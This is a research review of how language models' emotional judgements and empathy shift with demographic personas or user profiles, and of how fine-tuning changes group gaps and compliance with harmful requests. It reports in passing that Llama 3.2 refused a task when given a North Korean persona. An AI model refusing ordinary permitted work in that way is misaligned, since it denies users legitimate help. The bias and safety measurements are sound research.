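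The model's accuracy on surprise also fell, from 42% with no persona to 17% as a woman and 7% as a Black person, while human accuracy varied much less across groups. Only three of the 135 words are in this category, so the figures come from about 60 scenarios. Still, a drop from 42% to 7% is far too big for the model to be imitating how Black people read surprise.

When Llama played a Black observer, it portrayed that observer as worse at understanding people. These results don't mean that Llama misreads the emotions of Black users.

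### Reactions to the news

AlDahoul and colleagues ran the most recent and most careful of the persona studies. They told GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black male. Each persona then reacted to 300 true headlines and 300 false ones, such as one claiming that a retired MI5 agent had confessed on his deathbed to killing Princess Diana. The models chose a positive, neutral or negative rating for mood, anger, fear, confidence, sense of control and mental state. They did this for each headline once without a label and once, in a separate conversation, with a label saying whether it was true or false.

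Four models, six ratings and four kinds of headline gave 96 comparisons between Black and White personas. The difference was statistically significant in 84 of them, and in 82 of those the Black persona got the more negative emotion.

For unlabelled false headlines, the median odds ratio for Black compared with White personas was 0.64. This means that if half of a White persona's ratings were above some point on the scale, about 39% of a Black persona's would be. The equivalent figure is 44% for women compared with men and 46% for 60-year-olds compared with 25-year-olds, so the racial difference is about twice as large as either of the others. Some differences were much larger. For anger, after the models were told that a headline was false, the odds ratio for Black compared with White personas was 0.144 for GPT and 0.094 for Nemotron, which would lower the Black persona's figure to 13% and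 9% respectively.

The models seem to associate Black people with negative emotion whatever the news is about. If they were only simulating realistic reactions to stories about racism or policing, the gap should be concentrated in those stories. Two of the researchers coded all 600 headlines by topic without knowing which were true, and classed 42 as being about race, immigration or policing. The median odds ratio was 0.61 for those headlines and 0.59 for the rest.

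Telling the models the truth about a headline did not consistently narrow the racial gaps. When GPT learned that a headline was false, its ratings became more positive overall, but the racial gap in confidence grew from 0.14 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude's gaps narrowed, and on mood and sense of control they reversed, so that Black personas got the more positive ratings. These two reversals are the only exceptions among the 84 significant results, and the one for control rests on little data, because only 33 of 3,326 ratings were negative. On the other four scales, Claude gave nearly every persona the same positive answer.

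Age and gender effects were less consistent across models. After a headline was confirmed as true, GPT and Nemotron gave 60-year-olds more positive ratings than 25-year-olds, while Llama gave them more negative ones. For unlabelled false headlines, GPT gave women more negative ratings than men on all six scales, including anger, whereas Nemotron portrayed women as less angry than men but more controlled by others.

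AlDahoul and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't say whether real Black and White readers react differently to these headlines. They also used only one wording for the personas, which is a real weakness given how differently the labels "Black" and "African American" ranked for bias in the earlier study by Luz de Araujo and Roth. But the wording is unlikely to fully explain the results, because four models from four companies showed effects in the same direction.

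### When the group belongs to the user

In the experiments so far, users would notice the effect only after asking the model to adopt a persona. But many assistants now remember facts about their users, and Fang and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) tested whether this changes how well a model understands emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose his most likely emotion from joy, pride, relief, hope and guilt. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is.

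The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user is a White male historian with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, and the disadvantaged user is a Black woman who teaches history at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. The researchers tested 15 models with each profile in the system prompt. Seven showed a significant difference between the advantaged and disadvantaged versions, and the table gives their accuracy.

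| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the seven models did better for the advantaged user, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Qwen had the largest gap, nearly 7 points in favour of the disadvantaged user. In several models, adding either kind of profile lowered performance by more than the gap between the two users. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, lost about 20 points with either kind, and the difference between the two was under 3. The irrelevant details apparently interfered with the models' performance, and in most of the seven, details of hardship interfered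 slightly more.

The advantaged and disadvantaged profiles differ in wealth, career and family background, and often in race and gender too, so this experiment can't show which of these matters. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second one with 81 shorter profiles that combined three categories each of age, gender, religion and race. They also added an advice test, in which the user describes a distressing situation and the model chooses among four reactions that experts had ranked. The next table lists effects from these tests that were significant at the 5% level, compared with a White Christian man aged 35 to 64. In the understanding test, a coefficient of −0.061 means accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

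| User | Test | Models that did better | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Understanding | None | Mistral Large V2 (−0.061), Qwen3-4B (−0.023) |
| Non-binary | Understanding | R1-Distill-Llama (+0.035), Claude 3.7 (+0.018) | Qwen3-4B (−0.026, or −0.030 with reasoning) |
| Over 65 | Understanding | Mistral Large V2 (+0.034), Claude 3.7 with reasoning (+0.020) | R1-Distill-Llama (−0.047) |
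| Female | Advice | None | Claude 3.7 (−0.102, or −0.036 with reasoning) |
| Non-binary | Advice | Qwen3-4B with reasoning (+0.048), Mistral Large V2 (+0.029), DeepSeek-R1 (+0.020) | Claude 3.7 (−0.041) |
| Black | Advice | R1-Distill-Llama (+0.069) | None |

In three of the six rows, the direction of the difference depends on the model. It can also depend on the task within one model. Claude 3.7 understood emotions slightly better when the user was non-binary, but gave that user worse advice. The lower scores for Muslim users are more consistent, but they appear in only two of the models, and R1-Distill-Llama scored higher for Muslim users, though the difference fell just short of significance.

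The paper's main text is a little misleading when it describes Qwen3-4B as much better with Muslim and non-binary profiles, because the appendix gives negative estimates for both on the understanding test.

### Is the reply equally empathetic?

Both of those tests are multiple choice, so they don't show how a model would speak to an upset user. Researchers often score such replies with EPITOME, which rates three aspects of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong):

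- **Emotional reaction:** how much feeling the reply expresses towards the user. If the user's brother has broken the user's bicycle, "I'm so sorry, that's awful" would score well.
- **Interpretation:** how far the reply shows an understanding of what the user said, as in "It must feel as if he doesn't respect your things."
- **Exploration:** how far the reply looks into feelings and experiences that the user hasn't mentioned, as in "Has he done this before?"

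A reply can score well on one scale and badly on another. For example, many sympathetic replies express a lot of feeling but ask no questions. The scales also don't measure factual accuracy or the quality of advice.

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, used EPITOME to compare replies to 300 ISEAR events when the user had different profiles. They built 315 profiles from eight cultural regions, four genders and six age ranges, leaving out one or more of the attributes in some of them, and tested Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For an attribute $a$ on its own, they calculated

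$$\tau(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(s,a) - Y(s,\varnothing)\,\right]$$

where $Y(s,a)$ is the score of the reply to event $s$ when the profile contains only that attribute, and $Y(s,\varnothing)$ is the score with no profile. They then repeated the comparison with the other attributes present, averaging over their combinations.

Some large effects nearly disappeared in the second comparison. When Llama knew only that the user was 55 or older, its exploration score fell by 0.667, a third of the whole scale. When the profile could also include a gender and a culture, the score fell by 0.003. The effects of gender on the EPITOME scores shrank much less. They ranged from −0.61 to 0.13 in the first comparison and from −0.51 to 0.18 in the second. A test that gives the model a single fact about the user may therefore greatly exaggerate how much that fact would matter in the fuller profiles that real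 users have.

Malik and colleagues also report that some effects reversed. Used alone, "female" slightly raised Llama's anger scores for an event, but in combination it slightly lowered them. "Male" did the opposite. These shifts are all 0.007 or smaller, on emotion scores that run up to about 1, so a user would not notice them. The emotion-recognition half of the study is weak in general, since the models identified the correct emotion only 12% to 18% of the time.

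The models also differed. GPT-4o mini's replies became less empathetic with almost any profile, similar to the general drop in performance that profiles caused in the multiple-choice tests. Replies to users from Confucian cultures were unusually likely to contain words such as "filial" and "piety", which may be unwelcome when the user is upset about something unrelated to family. For these users, as for African-Islamic and Latin American ones, the content depended heavily on their culture as well as on what had happened to them.

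The models' results loosely matched human data. The models attributed stronger emotions to younger users than to older ones, as psychologists have found in people. But anger in human surveys is highest in African-Islamic countries, and the models did not reproduce this. They also attributed much less anger to users from Confucian cultures, which the surveys don't support.

### Personality prompts shift everyone together

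The studies so far kept the model's emotional manner the same and varied the group. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, varied the manner, which is closer to what an emotional persona does. They used prompts to make three models high or low in each of six personality traits, including agreeableness and emotionality (a tendency to be anxious and sentimental). The models then continued Wikipedia-style sentences about people of different genders, races, religions and so on, so the groups here are the people the model writes about. A program scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1.

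For each model and prompt, Feng and colleagues calculated the average difference between groups:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \mu_i - \mu_j \right|$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\mu_i$ is the average score for group $i$. Suppose a model scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for three religions. The pairs differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.2. If a kinder persona raises the scores to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, every group gets a warmer text and the gap is still 0.2.

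The prompts often changed the tone of the text a great deal, but they tended to change it similarly across demographic groups. Higher agreeableness usually made the text more positive, and for many other traits, both the high and the low versions did. Of 144 measured changes in the gap between groups, only a small minority were distinguishable from zero, and about seven would be expected by chance with that many tests.

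The clearest changes differed between models. In GPT-4o-mini, several prompts narrowed the gap between races by about 0.1, and others widened the gap between religions by a similar amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only large effect came from a prompt that made the model disagreeable, which widened the gender gap by 0.28. Only one of DeepSeek-V3.2's 48 measurements changed significantly. These results are evidence against the idea that a kind persona would also be fair.

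On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the personality prompts either left bias unchanged or increased it. Llama had the worst result when told to be low in honesty and humility, reaching the maximum bias score of 100 on both the physical appearance and social class questions. On a word-association test, the prompts rarely reduced bias, and the models started so close to the maximum score that there was little room for an increase.

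Feng and colleagues stress that they tested only short prompts and that fine-tuning might change biases that their prompts did not. Their result therefore doesn't predict the tone or gaps in a fine-tuned model, but it is a reason to measure the two separately.

### Which patterns recur

The link between Black personas and negative emotion, especially anger, is the strongest candidate for a general pattern. It appears in all four models that reacted to headlines and, in a different task, in Llama 405B. It hardly appears when the user, rather than the persona, is Black, and one model gave Black users better advice. Race seems to matter much more when a model plays a person than when it answers that person. A company that checks only how its assistant treats Black users could therefore miss the problem.

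The association of Asian people with shame also recurs, in Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 405B.

Language models don't consistently reproduce the stereotype of angry men and sad women. All five of the 2024 models did, but they had to name a single emotion, so they couldn't answer both "sad" and "angry". In the headline study, where the models rated anger on its own scale, GPT portrayed women as angrier than men. The models in that study are also newer, so the change of format may not fully explain the different result. Someone training an angry persona therefore can't assume that the base model associates anger more with men.

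Of 15 models, six were better at understanding emotions for advantaged users, eight showed no significant difference, and one showed the reverse. The effects of age and of being non-binary change direction between models so often that an average would hide them. Claude 3.7 gave worse advice to women, Claude Haiku showed a reversed racial gap, and Llama 3.2 refused when given a North Korean persona, but each of these results has so far appeared in only one model.

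A gap between demographic personas reported for one model may be reversed in another, so anyone who fine-tunes a model needs to measure the gaps in that model first.

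## What fine-tuning does to differences between demographic groups

There is very little direct evidence on how persona training changes the gaps between demographic groups in a base model. Many researchers have trained models on emotional text or compared demographic groups, but few have measured the same gap before and after emotional training. Even the worse stereotype scores under joy came from activation steering, which does not change the model's weights.

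*Enhancing Collective Intelligence in Large Language Models Through Emotional Integration* comes closest to studying this topic. Kadiyala and colleagues trained a model on emotional comments, then had it answer a question as thousands of different people. Studies that fine-tuned models on emotion labels, human ratings and survey answers show more clearly how training can change the differences between demographic groups, but none of them gave a model an emotional persona.

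### 15,064 personas and one question

Kadiyala and colleagues started with DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B, an "uncensored" model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly because they wanted a model that would express the full range of emotions. They trained a LoRA adapter on the GoEmotions comments, with rank and α both set to 16, a learning rate of 0.0002, and eight comments per update. To save memory, they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

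The question was how far it is from Fargo, North Dakota, to Seattle. The true distance is 1,426 miles, and any answer from 1,411 to 1,441 miles counted as correct.

The researchers put the question to 15,064 personas, each a combination of 18 attributes. These included age (18 to 80), gender (four options), occupation, education, income, cultural background (Middle Eastern, Western, Eastern, Latin American or African) and beliefs such as Christianity, Islam and atheism. Others were more trivial, such as a taste for video games or a preference for voice calls. Each prompt contained the question, either alone or with a persona, an emotional state or both.

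| What the prompt added | Accuracy before training | Crowd size | Accuracy after training | Crowd size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.55% | 3,228 | Not reported | – |
| A persona | 92.66% | 1,076 | Not reported | – |
| An emotion | 75.05% | 2,152 | 36.99% | 538 |
| A persona and an emotion | 75.46% | 538 | 31.68% | 4,842 |

Accuracy depended on how many answers the researchers pooled, so these percentages seem to describe crowds of personas rather than single answers. The crowd size is the smallest number of pooled answers whose accuracy came close to the best.

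With emotion-only prompts, training cut the crowd size from 2,152 to 538, which Kadiyala and colleagues interpret as a gain in efficiency. That interpretation is generous, given that accuracy halved. All six crowd sizes are multiples of 538, which is 15,064 divided by 28, so the researchers probably tried crowds only in steps of 538, and 538 may just be the smallest size they tried.

### Why a crowd might beat its members

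When many people guess a number, the average of their guesses is often more accurate than a typical guess, because some people guess too high and others too low. This effect is called the "wisdom of crowds", and Kadiyala and colleagues wanted to know whether emotional variety would help a crowd of simulated people in the same way.

An identity shows when this works. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the guesses, $c$ is their average and $\theta$ is the truth, then

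$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. The proof writes each member's error $x_i-\theta$ as $(x_i-c)+(c-\theta)$, squares it and averages over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

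If a crowd of three people guesses 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500 miles for a distance of 1,200 miles, the average guess is 1,300. That is off by 100 miles, so the crowd's squared error is 10,000. The members' squared errors are 10,000, 10,000 and 90,000, which average 36,667. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 26,667, from that average gives the crowd's squared error of 10,000.

Although the identity subtracts the variance, extra variety improves the crowd's guess only if it moves the average towards the truth. If the guesses were 900, 1,300 and 1,700, the variance would be four times as large, at 106,667, but the members' average squared error would rise to 116,667, and the crowd would still be wrong by 100 miles.

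This may be why personas helped the untrained model so much. A model that gets the same question thousands of times may make roughly the same mistake every time, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all the answers share. Personas might spread the answers on both sides of the truth. They might also make the model recall a better number. Either would improve crowd accuracy, so we can't tell from crowd accuracy which one happened.

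Crowd accuracy is an even worse guide to demographic gaps. If the true distance is 1,426 miles, and equal numbers of male and female personas guess 1,326 and 1,526 miles on average, the crowd's average is exactly right despite a 200-mile gap between the groups. If training then moved both groups' averages to 1,500 miles, the gap would disappear, but the crowd would be wrong by 74 miles.

### What the drop in accuracy can show

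Kadiyala and colleagues compared the model with and without the trained adapter. With the adapter, its accuracy on the question was 38 percentage points lower for emotion-only prompts and 44 points lower for combined prompts.

The drop is harder to attribute to emotion because the researchers had no control adapter, such as one trained on the same comments with the labels shuffled. Ordinary damage from fine-tuning could also explain it, since short Reddit comments do little to teach a model to estimate distances and the learning rate was 20 times the one in the Oxford study of warm models. The missing result for persona-only prompts would have helped distinguish these explanations. Those prompts started at 93% and didn't mention emotion, so a similar collapse would have suggested general damage.

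The design also uses only one question, so its 15,064 answers are little evidence of how the model would do on another route, let alone on a request for advice. An uncensored model may respond to training differently from a company's assistant, whose safety training affects what it will say about different groups.

The researchers trained the model on 27 emotions at once, then prompted it to adopt one of them while playing a persona, such as a divorced engineer who likes cooking. The experiment therefore tests how emotional training changes a model's response to persona prompts, not the effects of giving it a lasting emotional persona.

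Kadiyala and colleagues report results only by type of prompt, not by gender, age, culture or any other attribute, so it is unclear whether the emotional training widened, narrowed or didn't change the gaps between demographic groups. Their design would make the breakdown easy. If the four gender options were equally common, there would be about 3,766 personas for each, and anyone with the answers could compare the groups' average errors before and after training.

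### Gender and emotion labels

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a gender gap before and after training on emotion labels. The models read a description of a person in a photograph and chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. Gender here means the gender of the person described, not that of the user or the model's persona.

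The researchers took 1,000 captions and made two versions of each, one about a man and one about a woman, with everything else the same. They then compared how often each model chose each emotion for men and for women. Before training, Mistral-7B showed a significant difference on one emotion, pleasure.

To remove the gender difference by fine-tuning, they took 100 other captions, wrote a version of each for both genders and gave both versions the same emotion labels. They repeated every version ten times with the labels in random order, so that the model would not learn the order, and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on this data. Afterwards, none of the 26 emotions differed significantly between genders, and the smallest p-value was 0.19.

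The gap narrowed, but there was hardly any gap to begin with. In 26 tests at the 5% level, chance alone produces 1.3 significant results on average, and Mistral had one. Herbert and colleagues tested six models without training and got 4 significant results in 155 usable tests, when chance would produce about 8. Their results are consistent with no bias, although they conclude that most of the models show significant gender bias on at least one emotion.

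The chi-square test may have missed real differences because it treats the men's and women's captions as unrelated, although they come in matched pairs. A paired test, which counts only the pairs where changing the gender changed the label, would pick up smaller effects.

The total number of labels is slightly better evidence that training had an effect. Mistral originally gave women 3.0% more labels than men (3,008 against 2,920), and 0.5% more after training (5,739 against 5,711). But the total also nearly doubled, and nobody checked whether the new labels were right, so the gap may have narrowed because the model was labeling everyone less selectively.

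By the same test, all three kinds of prompt did worse than training. When the researchers told Mistral to disregard any gender bias, pleasure still differed significantly by gender, though only just. When they asked it to explain its reasoning first, happiness differed instead. A difference in one emotion out of 26 is again about what chance would produce. Herbert and colleagues also added two worked examples with identical labels, one about a woman and one about a man, who each wipe their eyes and smile at a photo. Five emotions then differed by gender, which chance would not easily explain. So two examples of equal treatment may not be enough to make a model treat men and women equally.

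The researchers also trained one adapter on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men. They tested both on the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The table shows how many times each adapter chose some of the emotions.

| Emotion | Trained on women | Trained on men |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |
| Sympathy | 544 | 403 |
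| Anger | 20 | 17 |
| Anticipation | 953 | 965 |

More than half of the 26 emotions differed significantly. Training on a dataset about one gender may lead a model to apply that gender's emotions to everyone. But Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that two random sets of 200 captions could also contain different mixtures of emotions. If the women's set happened to include more hospital scenes, its adapter would predict more suffering. Training two adapters on different random sets of women's captions would show how much of the difference comes from sampling.

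The pattern doesn't match the usual stereotypes. The adapter trained on men's data chose "fear" more often than the one trained on women's data, and the two hardly differed on anger. Both chose "anticipation" for more than 95% of the captions, so training on such small datasets may make a model overuse a few labels. If the gender-balanced adapter does the same, its results may be more even across genders partly because its labels depend less on the content of each caption.

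### Training on one group's ratings

A group can also influence training by rating replies that it neither wrote nor appears in. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Participants rated replies from the same pool for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. On average, men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were higher among Black participants than White participants, and higher among conservatives than liberals.

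The researchers then used LoRA and DPO to train seven models on each group's ratings separately, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

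Black participants rated the existing replies more favourably, so training on their ratings probably had less to correct. The results therefore don't show that they want less emotionally aware models. Opinions also varied within each group. Participants disagreed about 85% of the replies, and agreement on toxicity was only modest within every group.

How the developer handles disagreement among raters seems to matter more than whose ratings the developer uses. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote. A majority vote discards the minority's judgement, so it will most often discard the views of any demographic group that is usually in the minority.

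These results concern the model's overall manner. They don't show whether a model trained on women's ratings treats women better, so they can't establish whether a gap between groups widened or narrowed. They do suggest that if a developer builds a persona by asking people to pick the warmest replies, the persona will depend somewhat on who those people are.

### Fixing one country's personas at another's expense

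The clearest evidence that training can change a gap between demographic groups comes from survey answers, not emotion. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, each defined by country, sex, age group and education level. Every persona had at least ten real counterparts in the World Values Survey. The model played each persona 100 times, answering "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 to 10.

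The standard here is fidelity, so a gap between groups means that the model imitates one group more accurately than another. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance:

$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

$F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below $k$. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, the shares would differ by 1 at 7, 8 and 9, and the distance would be 3/9, or 0.33. If the model always answered 9, the distance would be only 0.11. Total variation distance would be 1 in both cases, because it ignores how far apart the answers are.

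For each of two models, Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five personas with the worst match, excluding any that merely had noisy survey data. All five were American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Chinese men for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. The researchers then trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on those personas' most common answers to survey questions about other subjects, such as politics and family. They left out every question about religion, so an improvement on the God question couldn't come from memorising the answer.

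Fine-tuning improved all five Bielik personas, by 17% on average. The distance for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, fell from 0.365 to 0.289. With Qwen, fine-tuning made four of the five personas worse.

The researchers re-tested all 63 personas, including those they had not trained on. The table gives the average distance by country. The figures after training combine the reported changes for trained and untrained personas.

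| Personas | Bielik before | Bielik after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.520 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.217 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| Largest gap between countries | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.235 |

Fine-tuning Bielik narrowed the gap between countries by about half, but mostly because the model got worse at imitating Chinese people. It deteriorated on 20 of the 23 Chinese personas. The average distance over all 63 personas rose slightly, from 0.232 to 0.245, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken this result for a success.

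Fine-tuning also changed which personas were matched worst. Before training, the five worst-matched personas were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance rose from about 0.125 to 0.439.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain this as a shift that affected every persona. Americans are much more religious than Chinese people on average (6.7 against 2.8 on the scale), so the adapter learned to give higher answers for everyone. This happened to improve the results for Slovaks, who average 6.4. An adapter for an angry persona could plausibly go wrong in the same way if its examples came from one group.

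The explanation fits Bielik well but Qwen poorly. Qwen already answered 7 or 8 for almost everyone, while 52% of real Chinese respondents answered 1. The researchers suggest that training on secular Chinese answers lowered Qwen's answers, and that this helped the American personas. But their plot for Chinese men over 65 shows the answers rising. They blame Qwen's small size and its earlier training, which may have taught it to avoid sounding dismissive of religion, but they tested neither idea.

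Another possible cause is that the training target is each group's most common answer, which doesn't show how much the group's members disagree. Americans are split, with many answering 10 and a smaller cluster answering 1, so no single answer can represent them. The Chinese distribution is easier to imitate, since a model that always answers 1 or 2 will match it fairly well without any other information about China. The change within each country is therefore more informative than the gap between countries.

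The study had no control adapter. One trained on Slovak answers, or on a random selection of personas, might have caused some of the same damage. The evidence also comes from one training run per model and one survey question. The researchers report that Bielik's side effects grew with cultural distance from the training group, with a correlation of 0.57, but with only three countries, that mostly reflects the difference between China and the other two.

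The breakdown by country is still valuable because it shows side effects of the training that can't be seen in the average. Across the 58 personas outside Bielik's training set, the average change was 0.019 and not statistically significant, because improvements for Slovak personas cancelled much of the harm to Chinese personas.

### Learning people instead of groups

Bielik's adapter seems to have learned something coarser than a group's opinions, but an adapter can also learn the habits of particular people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA to predict how individuals would rate a text. They combined five datasets in which people had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Together, the datasets contain 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people, along with each person's age, gender, race and education.

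The study trained the model with four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the rater's demographic attributes, the text with the rater's ID number, and the text with both. It ran each version 30 times with different random seeds, far more than most fine-tuning studies do.

When the model was tested on new texts judged by raters it had seen in training, adding the raters' demographic attributes improved its predictions a little. Adding each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number brought no substantial further gain. The small improvement from the attributes therefore doesn't show that the model had learned how, for example, older women judge politeness.

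The researchers then tested the model on people who were not in its training data. Demographic attributes barely helped with these people, which suggests that the model had not learned how groups differ.

The reason is that some combinations of attributes are rare enough to identify a single rater. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 who had not gone beyond high school. Orlikowski and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of rater separately and found that the attributes helped mainly with people whose combination was unique and made no consistent difference for people with common ones.

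There may not have been much group difference to learn. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in such ratings. All the raters were in the United States, and the fine-tuning results come from one model, apart from a smaller check with Mistral 7B. A model might learn how a group's answers are distributed even if it can't predict any one member's answer.

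The experiment undermines the assumption that putting demographic attributes in the training data teaches a model about demographic groups. Identifying individuals did make the model better at reproducing disagreement between raters, which a group label tends to obscure. The experiment doesn't measure a gap between groups before and after training, so it can't show whether training changed that gap.

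This problem is especially likely with emotion datasets, because splitting them by emotion and several demographic attributes leaves very few writers in each group. If a dataset contains one angry elderly Muslim, the model may learn how that person complains and repeat it whenever someone asks for an angry elderly Muslim. A developer can check for this by keeping some writers out of the training data entirely, rather than only some of their messages.

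## Training methods that limit unwanted side effects

Researchers have tried to train expressive models without the usual side effects by changing the training data, adding a constraint to the loss, or switching between adapters as the conversation changes. Most of their tests measure how models handle harmful requests, and a good result doesn't show that a model treats demographic groups equally. For example, a model might comply with 50% of harmful requests from both men and women before retraining, then with 20% from men and 40% from women afterward. It would be safer on average, but it would now have a 20-point gap between the two groups.

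### Disagreeable users and calm replies

Warm training conversations tend to be friendly on both sides, so they may include no examples of a warm but firm reply to a difficult user. Cheung and Yang, who had found that empathy datasets can weaken refusals in small models, tried to fix this by making the users in the training conversations less agreeable.

Their second experiment used about 3,000 exchanges from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote them in three ways:

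- **Warm replies.** The user's message stayed the same, and GPT-4o made the reply warmer, following the instructions from the Oxford study.
- **Disagreeable users.** GPT-4o made the user's message blunt and sceptical without changing the request, and the reply stayed the same.
- **Both.** GPT-4o made the user disagreeable and also made the reply warm and de-escalating, so that it acknowledges tension without returning any hostility.

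The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model complied with after training.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 60.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 |
| Warm replies | 49.0 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Disagreeable users | 35.7 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Both | 41.3 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 27.7 |

Rewriting both sides led to less compliance than warm replies alone in all four models, though Qwen and SmolLM3 still complied slightly more than before any fine-tuning. On another 265 prompts, many of them disguised attacks, rewriting both sides led to less compliance than warm replies alone in three models but more in Qwen (37.7% against 32.1%).

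The improvement doesn't seem to come from the de-escalating replies, since adding them to the disagreeable users raised compliance in three of the four models, by 24 points in SmolLM3. The replies are meant to restore warmth. By the GPT-2 metric from the Oxford study, disagreeable users alone made Qwen and Mistral slightly colder than their base models, while rewriting both sides made all four models warmer. Llama and Mistral gained about half as much warmth as they did from warm replies alone, and Qwen and SmolLM3 gained at least as much. The metric is crude, so these figures only roughly indicate what users would notice.

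It is harder to say how much the disagreeable users helped, because the experiment did not include training on the unedited conversations, which might have lowered compliance just as much. The "disagreeable users" data has both blunter users and less warm replies than the "warm replies" data. The instructions for de-escalating replies also told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed, which the Oxford instructions did not. The method needs no safety labels, as Cheung and Yang say, but some of GPT-4o's own safety training may have entered the data this way.

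In a third experiment, they applied the method to 1,000 examples from MentalChat16K, a set of counselling conversations. All four models did better on both safety tests after training on conversations with both sides rewritten than after training on warm replies. SmolLM3 complied with 8% of the 300 harmful requests, down from 25% with warm replies, and Llama with 34%, down from 61%. Qwen complied with 66%, down from 74%, but its rate before any training was 51%. In the second experiment, that starting rate was 40%, apparently on the same test, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

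After correcting for the testing of four models, three of the eight comparisons with warm replies were significant in the second experiment and five of eight in the third. Because the choice of low agreeableness came from tests on Llama, Cheung and Yang acknowledge a circularity in the Llama results and treat the other three models as the main evidence. In those models, one of six comparisons was significant in the second experiment and four of six in the third.

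The method also has drawbacks. In the second experiment, accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points compared with the base models. There are no MMLU scores for the models trained on warm replies alone, so the drop may come from fine-tuning in general. The models may also have become less helpful, which the experiments didn't measure. In one long conversation, a user asked five questions about a tool for testing website security, and the model began every answer with nearly the same description of the tool. It avoided answering the harmful final request, but it also left harmless questions unanswered.

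Cheung and Yang suggest a geometric explanation. If the directions for warmth and compliance in a model's activations are similar, training for warmth will also push the model towards compliance. Their method is supposed to separate the two directions. In Llama, it reduced the cosine similarity between them from 0.846 to 0.026, but training on warm replies alone reduced it to 0.029. In Qwen and SmolLM3, training on warm replies also reduced the similarity, yet compliance rose. The geometry may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the difference between the two datasets.

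None of the three experiments compared demographic groups. GPT-4o had to write as a blunt, sceptical person, and it could have drawn on stereotypes about who is blunt.

### Whose agreeableness matters

In the *Persona Cartography* experiments, Baines and colleagues found that making the assistant less agreeable increased its compliance with harmful requests. This need not contradict the benefits of disagreeable training data, because in the rewritten conversations the user is blunt while the assistant stays warm and steady. If the loss covers only the assistant's words, as is usual, the model learns to be agreeable towards a disagreeable person.

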